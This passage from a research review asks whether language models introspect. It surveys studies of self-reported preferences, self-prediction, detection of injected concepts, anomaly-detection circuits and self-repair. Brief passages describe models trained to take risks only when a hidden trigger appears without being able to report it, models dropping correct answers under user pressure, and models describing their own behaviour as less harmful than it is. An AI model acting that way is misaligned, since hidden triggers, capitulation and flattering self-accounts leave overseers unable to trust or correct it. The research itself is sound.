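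Plunkett and colleagues used a new set of choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine being the agent and say how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, so the reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated with these weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense about what people want in a flat.

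Accuracy improved when Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports. Training on examples for half the agents raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 in one model and 0.75 in the other. The highest figure the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. For 100 new agents whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves, the correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

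The spread to new agents is impressive, but it may not come from better access to an internal state. The model could guess the weights with the same common sense it uses to imagine which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and the training may have taught it to express such guesses as numbers. No other model tried to guess the weights, so the experiment doesn't test privileged access. Even for the trained agents, the model may have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings the way it learns any fact about a character. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. They point out that training the models on choices may also have disposed them to report the weights.

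### One vector for the behaviour and its description

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple way for this to happen. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside it. The output for an input *x* becomes

h = W x + (α/r) · B A x

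where *r* is the rank of the correction and α is a constant. If the rank is 1, A is a single row **a** and B a single column **b**, so the correction is α · (**a** · x) · **b**. Whatever the input, such an adapter can only add more or less of the one vector **b**. If the amount hardly varies, fine-tuning has the same effect as concept injection.

Wang and colleagues trained adapters of rank 64, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. The vectors they added were nearly always close to parallel, even when the model read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A single vector trained directly, with no change to the weights, also made the model choose as the training examples did and describe its attitude to risk about as accurately as it did after full fine-tuning. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the vector from a model trained to avoid risk, the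 top words included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for "reduce" in other languages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its circuits use these representations. On their account, training rewards only the model's choices between lotteries, and it changes those choices by strengthening the representation of risk. This also changes how the model answers questions about risk, because the circuits for answering them use the same representation.

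This process also works when the subject is not the model. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on the distances and directions from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities. The model could then sometimes name the city, and adding a vector was again enough to produce this ability. Working out that City 12345 is Tokyo is not introspection, so a model's ability to describe what it has learned from examples is not in itself evidence that it examines itself.

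Bozoukov and colleagues extended the finding to insecure code and the word game. Their figures above come from rank-1 adapters in a single layer. Adapters of rank 32 in every layer did only slightly better on the word game and no better on the other tasks. They also tested vectors from one behaviour on questions about another, and found that there was evidently no general vector for accurate self-description. Vectors from risk training produced the expected answers about insecure code at most 22% of the time, and vectors from code training did so for risk at most 11% of the time.

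They also found that the risk and code vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues got quite different vectors from training runs on the same task that differed only in random seed.

A fixed vector did not produce accurate descriptions of every habit. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly but couldn't report that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had had more success with this test. A vector that represents risk makes the word "risk" more likely, but it doesn't specify the condition under which the model takes risks.

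When a model calls itself risk-seeking, this is better described as self-modelling with a simple mechanism than as introspection. It does meet the narrowest reading of the definition used here, because the vector is part of the model's current state and causes the accurate answer from inside the network. But the network can turn a representation of risk into the word "risk" without registering anything about itself, much as in Lindsey's example, where stimulating a "love" concept makes the model say "love". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests, however, that the mechanism may be related to the one that detects injected concepts.

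### Predicting one's own answers

Naphade and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with random words, and it could then name those words. This ability may have an equally simple cause. They also taught the model arbitrary second words, and it became better at predicting those too. They think the model learns to connect its answer to a prompt with questions about that answer, and that this may explain current introspective abilities more generally. Researchers could check whether Qwen had only learned to associate a word with the prompt by asking it which word a different assistant would begin with. If Qwen gave the same word, it would have learned nothing about itself.

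In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by asking models about a property of the answer they would give. For example, a model that continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should say that the second character of its response would be "o". The model had to reply without first writing out the answer or any reasoning. Before training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%.

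Models trained on the same facts about another model predicted it less accurately than it predicted itself. GPT-4o learned from examples of how Llama 3.1 70B behaved, but predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, compared with Llama's own 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's own 49.4%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, general capability can't explain the difference. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

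In another test, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

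Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it may compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the predictions followed the change in behaviour. It would also explain why models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because one pass through the network can't compute the whole story.

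In the discussion of the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptic argues that the trained model simply reads the question as "What is the second letter of the answer to this?" Another participant replies that a model shows at least minimal introspection if it does this correctly on questions where its answers differ from other models'. Both could be right about how the model does it. A person asked what they would say to 17 × 6 can work out 102 and report it without examining their own mind, so the prediction is about them only in the sense that they did the calculation.

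### Does similarity explain the advantage?

If models predict by simulating, each will have an advantage in predicting itself. Suppose a model always works out its own answer and then extracts the right letter 60% of the time, which makes it right about itself 60% of the time. If it uses the same answer to predict a model that agrees with it on half the prompts, it will be right about 30% of the time, plus some lucky matches. The advantage depends on how similar the two models are, so an exact copy of the model would predict it just as well as it predicts itself.

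Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether any advantage remains after accounting for similarity. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no training in self-prediction. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, they measured which sentence a model found more probable:

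Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a second score, Meta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its Meta scores should follow its own Direct scores more closely than they follow the Direct scores of a nearly identical model.

The correlation between the models' answers about grammar (Meta) and the probabilities they assigned (Direct) never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model, although the models judged grammar well by both methods. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a model that differed only in its random seed. The result was the same when the models chose the better next word in news articles, Wikipedia text and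 nonsense text.

Song and colleagues accept that a null result can't rule out introspection in other settings or larger models, and *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) makes the same point about their conclusion. Their experiment doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' result, because Binder's models showed a clear advantage only after training, but it shows that a control is missing. Researchers could train a second Llama from a different random seed, teach it the first one's answers, and see whether it predicts them as well as the first one does, in which case the advantage would come from similarity.

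Lindsey thinks a language model has a better model of itself than of others, because it has access to its own learned abstractions. But Lindsey doesn't think the experiments show that a model represents how it processes information. That seems the fairest reading, because a network can use its own machinery to predict its answer without a second process that observes that machinery.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. Naphade and colleagues found that untrained models were on average better at predicting their own behaviour than other models were (p = 0.02), but they did not control for similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. The model that learned about the other did as well as the one that learned about itself, so the study found no sign of privileged access.

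A model can even learn about itself from examples of another model, if the two are similar. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fit the trained model's own behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was supposed to explain. This happened only while the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to how the trained model behaved. One possible reason is that it's easier for training to connect the words of an explanation to computations already in the network than to build a separate representation of the other model.

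### Habits spread over many prompts

Self-simulation could help a model predict its next word, but it is less useful for predicting how often the model will do something across hundreds of situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions by models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objects.

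When the models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with what they did at only 0.04 on average. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking them what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor of a model's behaviour, at 0.35. The models seem to predict their own behaviour by applying what they have learned about how AI assistants tend to behave.

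Asking models about themselves did lower the rates of harmful behaviour they predicted, by 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user who objected, whatever the subject. Larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour, although the comparison could have missed a small improvement.

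Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement was also narrow. Training models to predict rates didn't help them predict from exact questions, and training them to predict single answers didn't help them predict general tendencies.

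Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's answer to a single prompt is present in the network while it processes that prompt, so training can connect a report to it. The rate of a behaviour over many prompts is not present in any one pass, so training can only teach the model to recall that rate as a stored fact. This would also explain why a model trained to take risks can describe itself so well. Its habit depends on a vector that fine-tuning adds on every pass, including the one in which the model answers a question about itself. An ordinary tendency that depends on the details of each prompt may have no such state to report.

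### Training a model to report disturbances

Experiments on injected vectors come closer to introspection, because the correct answer depends on the model's state at that moment. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept, varying the layer and strength of the injection during training. Averaged over many layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3% respectively.

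Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the models could pick the more strongly disturbed of two sentences, which they had not been trained to do. With the version of the training that helped it most on this task, the smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model went from tending to pick the less disturbed sentence to doing barely better than chance, though Hahami and colleagues call this generalisation. The larger models stayed below 50%.

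There was some transfer, but only in some settings, so it is hard to see in the averages. At its best combination of layer and strengths, the smallest model compared strengths no better than chance before training and perfectly afterwards. But the trained task and the comparison task are similar, because a model can do both by picking the sentence with the largest disturbance.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect and name injected concepts without a comparison. They used 500 concepts for training and tested the models on 121 others. Training raised the share of new concepts that Qwen2.5 32B detected from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named 71.2% correctly. None of the seven trained models raised a false alarm in the main test. The results on new concepts show that the models had not just memorised a list.

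The model's learned ability to detect disturbances extended only to some kinds. Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated concept vectors in several other ways and gave them all the same length. They compared these with the training vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of the vectors from methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those from methods with a similarity below 0.3. It detected no random vectors, which it had learned to reject during training. It had therefore learned to detect certain directions rather than anything unusual in its activations.

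In signal detection terms, a detector has to be built for a particular direction to work well. If the residual stream varies normally, the best detector for a known vector *v* at strength α has a sensitivity of

α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes how much the residual stream usually varies in each direction. Sensitivity grows with strength, and it is highest in directions where ordinary text causes little variation. But a detector for one direction can miss a disturbance in another, however strong. Success at detecting trained concepts therefore tells us little about whether a model could notice an unfamiliar kind of disturbance.

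### What transfer says about a shared mechanism

If all these self-reports came from one general ability, training on one kind should help with the others. So far, training has mostly helped with tasks similar to the training task. Binder and colleagues' models improved on a task that resembled their training, but not consistently on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. The risk vector did not work on questions about insecure code, or vice versa, and the detectors trained by Fonseca Rivera and Africa missed vectors in unfamiliar directions.

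This is evidence against a general ability, but it doesn't rule out shared parts. Two tasks could use the same internal signal but need separate training to connect it to their answers, so training on one would leave the other unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's analysis of Gemma supports this possibility. As injected disturbances for different concepts pass through the layers, they gradually turn towards a common direction that leads to a report. A simple linear formula predicts the result well, and a similar formula works almost as well in the model before training. But the direction it predicts there doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing computation to a new output.

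A model can learn to report a disturbance accurately without getting any better at resisting it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. This was partly because the original models often produced garbled text under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent.

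Transfer between very different tasks would be better evidence for a shared mechanism. Researchers could train a model to report how much weight it gives each factor in its choices, then test whether it detects injected concepts it has never encountered. If it detected more of them without raising more false alarms, the improvement would be hard to explain by practice with the answer format or by a single vector for one habit. They could also train a model to detect injections, then ask it to describe a habit it had learned separately. If neither kind of training helped with the other task, then detecting a present state and describing a lasting habit probably depend on different mechanisms and might have developed for different reasons.

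## What do the circuits suggest the ability developed for?

We could learn where a circuit for detecting injected thoughts came from by looking at its everyday task and its characteristic mistakes, as with induction heads. Macar and colleagues traced one such circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, and Zou and colleagues found another in three smaller models. Both circuits have parts that control whether the model reports a disturbance at all.

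### A default "no" and what switches it off

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to look inside the MLPs. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP with a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. As with sparse autoencoders, many of the features have a recognisable meaning. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found the following steps.

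1. In the layers just after the injection, the disturbance activates many "evidence carriers". Each one responds to particular directions in the residual stream, and its activity grows with the strength of the injection.
2. The evidence carriers write to the residual stream in directions that suppress "gate" features, most of which lie in layers 45 to 61.
3. The gates normally favour "no" over "yes". When the evidence carriers suppress them enough, the model can answer "yes".

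A typical gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls whether the experimenter adds a concept vector or subtracts it. No single evidence carrier could produce this pattern, but many together can. In simplified form,

gate = max(0, b − Σ_i w_i · max(0, u_i · αv))

where αv is the injected vector, b is the gate's resting activity, u_i is the direction that carrier *i* responds to, and w_i is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate. Reversing the sign of v activates a different set of carriers, but these also suppress the gate. A similar arrangement in Claude Opus 4.1 would explain why it detected subtracted concept vectors about as well as added ones.

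Macar and colleagues tested the gates by taking trials with an injection and resetting the 200 features that most favoured "no" to their activity on control trials. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this ablation, but it switches the gates back on, whereas deleting the gates should make "yes" more likely. In the reverse test, they copied the suppressed gates into trials without an injection, and the model then claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most favoured "yes" had no such effect. The model therefore seems to report an injection because the features favouring "no" are suppressed, rather than because other features push it towards "yes".

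Layer 45 mattered more than the other layers. Replacing the output of its MLP with that output's average from trials without an injection cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The evidence carriers are much more spread out. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. But removing all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

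A simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes", does not fully account for detection. Macar and colleagues divided 500 concepts into those the model detected often and those it seldom detected, and calculated the average difference between the two groups. If this one direction explained detection, swapping the vectors' components along it should turn successes into failures, and swapping everything else should do nothing. Swapping the components along the direction lowered detection of the first group from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything else lowered it almost as far, to 44.4%. The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts, first A minus B and then B minus A. With pairs from the group that the model detected often, both versions triggered detection 23.3% of the time. A single "yes" direction could not produce that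 result, because the two vectors are exact opposites.

### What the parts do on ordinary text

Many gates are active on words before or within negative answers to questions, so their usual function appears to be answering "no", which isn't specific to introspection. The evidence carriers are more varied. Some respond to subjects related to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite" or astronomical phenomena for "constellations". Others respond to general features of conversation, including emphatic interjections and informal changes of topic.

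These general features fit the by-product account well. A model predicts text better if it represents that a speaker is surprised or about to change the subject, because this changes which words are likely to come next. An injected concept could activate the same features, since it puts the model in a state similar to the one an abrupt change of subject produces. On this account, pretraining produced signals that something unexpected has come up, and post-training produced a default "no" that enough of these signals can override. Neither needed to develop for reporting internal states.

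There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Another language model wrote the feature descriptions from the passages where each feature was most active, and a feature can behave differently in other text. Also, the features with clear descriptions are a tiny sample of the evidence carriers, and the model detects injections nearly as well without them. The carriers together suppress the gates, but we don't know that interjection features contribute much to that suppression.

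The circuit doesn't look like a simple signal of doubt. The average difference between detected and undetected concepts gives a direction that points towards words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and away from "confused" and "ambiguous". The model also detected a concept more readily when its vector strongly favoured the concept's own name (a correlation of 0.61 with position along this direction). If injections triggered the model's usual mechanism for saying "I don't know", vague concepts should have been easier to detect.

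An experiment by Macar and colleagues also provides some evidence against Lindsey's suggestion that the ability comes from modelling characters. They changed who was speaking. When they removed the speakers' labels or asked the "user" to detect the injection, detection became weaker but there were still no false alarms. When they presented the model as a character called Bob, or asked it to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, it reported injections that hadn't happened. A general mechanism for reporting characters' thoughts should have done better. However, a scene about injecting thoughts into an AI is more interesting if the AI notices one, so the model may have reported injections to make a better story.

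### When the gates appeared

In the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the most important gate responds much less to injections, and its characteristic rise and fall is weak. Two other leading gates don't show this pattern at all. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training developed the gating mechanism rather than just bringing out one that already existed.

They followed the same transcoder features in both versions of the model, but features fitted to one version may describe the other less well. They also found that no single MLP in the base model stood out as layer 45 did. This adds little, because the base model can't detect injections and reports them just as often when there are none. The comparison shows that the gates changed during post-training, but not when the evidence carriers first responded to disturbances, which could have been much earlier.

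### What a single vector can add

Macar and colleagues also tried to improve detection by training a single bias vector, leaving the network's existing weights unchanged. They added this vector to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, in which the correct answer either named the injected concept or denied an injection. At layer 29, the vector raised the detection rate for 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, without any false alarms. The share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

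The vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether there has been an injection. That information must come from the network's existing weights. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to report. Signal detection theory shows how this could work with few false alarms. If an injection raises the internal signal by 4 standard deviations and the threshold for a report is 5, the model reports 16% of injections. If the vector lowers the threshold to 3, the model reports 84%, but false alarms are still only about 0.1%, so a test on 100 new concepts might not produce any. The vector could also have made the network more sensitive, by moving some features into a range where they respond more strongly.

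Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse had a less selective effect. Detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. If there were between 100 and 1,000 control trials, a lower threshold for reporting an injection would by itself account for between two thirds and all of the rise in detection.

Training probably did not select directly for the ability to report injections. The bias vector has only a few thousand numbers and was trained in a single pass through the examples, yet it produced an improvement that Google's entire post-training had not produced. If post-training had rewarded the model for reporting disturbances like these, it would probably have led to at least part of this improvement. Training may still have selected the underlying signal for another use.

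### Attention heads that control whether and where

Zou and colleagues' ten-position task also included trials without an injection, where the right answer was "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B identified the right position on 44% to 66% of trials with an injection and answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without one.

In each model, Zou and colleagues searched the middle layers for a set of 32 attention heads that together controlled *whether* the model named a position. They call these gate heads. Copying the heads' outputs from a disturbed trial into an undisturbed one made the model name positions more often, and copying in the other direction made it answer "none". One or two later heads, which they call router heads, guide *where* the model places the disturbance.

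To separate the two roles, the researchers set the gate heads to the outputs they produce when one position is disturbed, and the router heads to the outputs they produce when a different position is disturbed. The model named the routers' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gates' position on only 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads had their undisturbed outputs, giving the router heads their outputs from a disturbance did not fully restore the reports. The router heads therefore carry the location, and the gate heads strongly affect whether the model uses it.

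They also looked at why some concepts are easier to locate. On their main measure, the easier concepts changed the gate heads' input only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as the harder ones. But the heads' queries, the vectors they use to find relevant positions, matched those changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The circuit therefore responds more strongly to some directions than to others, so it probably did not develop as an all-purpose alarm.

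The two studies agree that one mechanism controls whether the model reports anything and a partly separate one supplies the details. They disagree about attention. Macar and colleagues found no individual head that mattered, and removing a whole layer of attention hardly affected detection. They say the role of attention remains unclear. Zou and colleagues built their account from attention heads and did not study MLPs.

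Part of this disagreement probably comes from the experiments.

| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Continues up to and during the answer | On one earlier token |
| Answer | Free text, graded by another model | A single token |
| Parts they removed or replaced | One attention layer or MLP at a time, or groups of MLP features | Up to 32 attention heads at once |

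When the injection continues up to the answer, MLPs can process the disturbance at the position where the model replies, but attention has to carry the information forward if only an earlier token is disturbed. The number of heads replaced also matters, because other heads may compensate for the loss of one. Researchers could test both explanations by disturbing a single earlier token in Gemma 3 27B and replacing many heads together. If the heads then proved necessary and still acted through the layer-45 gates, the two accounts would describe successive parts of one circuit.

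### A detector for anything odd

Both circuits could belong to an anomaly detector that responds whenever the network's state is unusual for the context, whatever the cause. Singh and colleagues looked at two kinds of test that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection, and they think such a detector explains the reports of injected thoughts.

In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations. They showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that this could be done without access to the activations. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the words before they enter the first layer, and these did as well as the models or better, because the labels followed ordinary properties of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical.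 When Singh and colleagues instead based the labels on a direction in the activations that didn't follow the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

The same thing happened with a test of whether models know which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger, such as that the capital of France is Paris or that it is Rome. Given examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B correctly sorted the strength of its original belief into one of three classes 46% of the time. A classifier given only word vectors for the two cities' names was right about 49% of the time. A theory of how introspection arose therefore doesn't have to explain success on either test, because a model can do this well just by reading the text.

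A model can't detect concept injection from the text, which is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called these trials injections. This may be partly because neither choice describes a manipulative prompt well. But the models also failed when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Llama was close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B could not distinguish the two kinds of manipulation either.

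Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are evidence only that the models are sensitive to irregularity. Zou and colleagues still count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access, which seems right under the definition of introspection used here. A passenger who feels dizzy may not know whether the sea or a pill caused it, but still knows about the dizziness in a way that others don't. Singh and colleagues also point out that a genuine monitor could represent what is in a state without representing where the state came from.

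The same detector can thus give a model privileged access on some trials and not on others. Anyone who reads a prompt saying that the model is obsessed with bread can tell that something is odd, but when an experimenter injects "bread", only the model has any evidence of it.

The models mistook strange prompts for injections, which is the kind of error one would expect from a circuit that normally responds to strange text. This is some of the best evidence that the ability developed as a by-product, although it comes from a few models whose answers also depended on how the question was worded.

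It is less clear whether such a detector can read the model's ordinary states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied this by fine-tuning models to report simple quantities with known values, such as the activity of one neuron, on ordinary text. The reports became accurate, but when the researchers replaced the value with another, the reports mostly did not change to match, except for early layers near the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information.

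Training on replaced values as well as natural ones fixed most of this. Even then, the models used overlapping but different sets of attention heads for the two cases. The heads for replaced values often attended to the relevant token only when someone had intervened. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model that reports replaced values well and natural ones badly is detecting anomalies without reading its normal state. Experiments with injected concepts test only the ability to detect anomalies, so they are weak evidence that a model could report a thought that arose in the usual way.

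### Networks that repair damage they never met

Language models also respond in an orderly way to unfamiliar disturbances other than injected thoughts. If researchers disable part of a network, later parts often make up for some of the loss. Kevin Wang and others first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, in a circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named it after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

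Researchers gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a player is known for. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and some late MLPs that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits.

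Kevin Wang and others had suspected that models develop backup components because of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout. This surprised them, because components never fail when the model is in use. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break a component, which would make a backup useful, but they didn't test this.

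Later work makes much of the repair look accidental. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads in several models and measured the effect on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes overcorrected. They found that part of it came from the normalisation step before the logits. Disabling a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then enlarges what remains. The logit of the right token changes by

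Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself contributes. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit falls by 0.31, not 0.5, although no other part of the network has responded to the loss. On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's contribution in many layers, a figure that Rushing and Nanda regard as rough.

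Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda also suggest that each layer may reduce the error left by earlier ones. A later head would then do a job simply because earlier layers had not done it. They first assumed that the repair was purposeful, but came to think that it may be a side effect of other mechanisms.

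Training can strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one GPT-2 head grew during fine-tuning on the name task. It suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as the reasons, but leaves this for later research.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related kind of correction in undamaged networks during ordinary use. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, OLMo and Gemma, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written to the residual stream. In OLMo, the pattern appeared only about a fifth of the way through pretraining, so the network had learned it. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

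If a small disturbance Δ points in a suitable direction, the next layer responds by writing about λΔ, so what remains is

(1 + λ) · Δ

In many of the directions that layers use most, λ was close to −1, which cancels the disturbance completely. In others it was about 0.5, which strengthens it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they have not tested this.

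This is self-monitoring in the broad sense, and it developed while the model was learning to predict text. It could make later layers sensitive to states that don't fit the context, and a detector of injected thoughts could use that sensitivity. But the link is speculative. Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's own output rather than adding a foreign concept, and correction that cancels a disturbance would leave the model less of it to report.

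Self-repair is still a useful precedent because it shows that a network can respond sensibly to new interference that training didn't prepare it for. It also suggests checking for passive explanations of the fall in a gate's activity. An injected vector usually makes the residual stream longer, whatever the vector's sign, so normalisation shrinks everything else, possibly including the signal that keeps the gate active. Some of the fall could therefore happen without any detection. This can't be the whole explanation in Gemma, because removing the evidence carriers raises the gate's activity again, and the base model has the same normalisation but only a weak version of the pattern.

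### What a circuit can't show about its history

Self-repair also limits what researchers can conclude from disabling parts of a network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the effect in GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Disabling its three main heads reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In the intact network, a dormant backup can look exactly like a part that does nothing. So Macar and colleagues' failure to find an important attention head does not show that attention is unimportant.

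Removing a part can also give a misleading idea of what it is for. Researchers called the eight heads backups because they acted as backups in the experiment. But Rushing and Nanda report that, on a wider range of text, some of these heads also move names in intact models. The experiment didn't show this because it only tested them in a case where other heads had already moved the name. "Gate" and "evidence carrier" also describe what features do in an experiment, and those features may have other functions.

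Even a complete description of the circuit would not explain why it developed. Training might have strengthened it because noticing odd text lowers the loss, because a good assistant says "no" unless it has evidence for "yes", or because resisting prefills requires a comparison with earlier states. Each of these could produce a layer that produces "no" by default and many weak signals that override it, but only some would mean that training selected for self-monitoring.

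Researchers could narrow this down by asking Gemma ordinary questions to which the answer is usually "no", such as whether a passage contains a spelling mistake, and checking whether the same layer-45 gates switch off when there is one. If they do, the gates belong to a general mechanism for answering questions, which would favour the by-product account. If they switch off only for disturbances inside the network, some part of training must have favoured a more specialised detector. Researchers could look for that part by repeating preference training without the examples that seem most likely to have produced the detector.

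## Does self-monitoring arise where it is useful and not elsewhere?

The circuit in Gemma could have developed in several ways, so evidence that training selected for self-monitoring has to come from experiments that change the training. If training selected for it, networks that monitor themselves should do better at their task than networks that don't. The monitoring should also appear when training rewards it, even indirectly, but not when researchers remove that reward and leave everything else the same.

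The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Aoyama and colleagues came close for induction heads by varying how often copying was correct. Rewarding abstention differently can make a model say "I don't know" more often or stop saying it, but this shows only a change in what the model says, not in any signal behind it. Retraining a large language model for every comparison is expensive, so the best-controlled experiments use small networks that learn a single task.

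### Keeping track of one's own attention

According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano helped develop, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention because this makes attention easier to control. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested the idea on a program that moved a paddle to catch a falling ball. The ball appeared on a 10 × 10 grid, and random noise covered everything outside a 3 × 3 spotlight that the program could move. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was.

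With the second grid, the program scored about 3.5 of 5 possible points for keeping the spotlight on the ball. Without it, the program scored only about 0.4 after training. In principle it could have found the spotlight by looking for the patch without noise, but it didn't learn to do this well.

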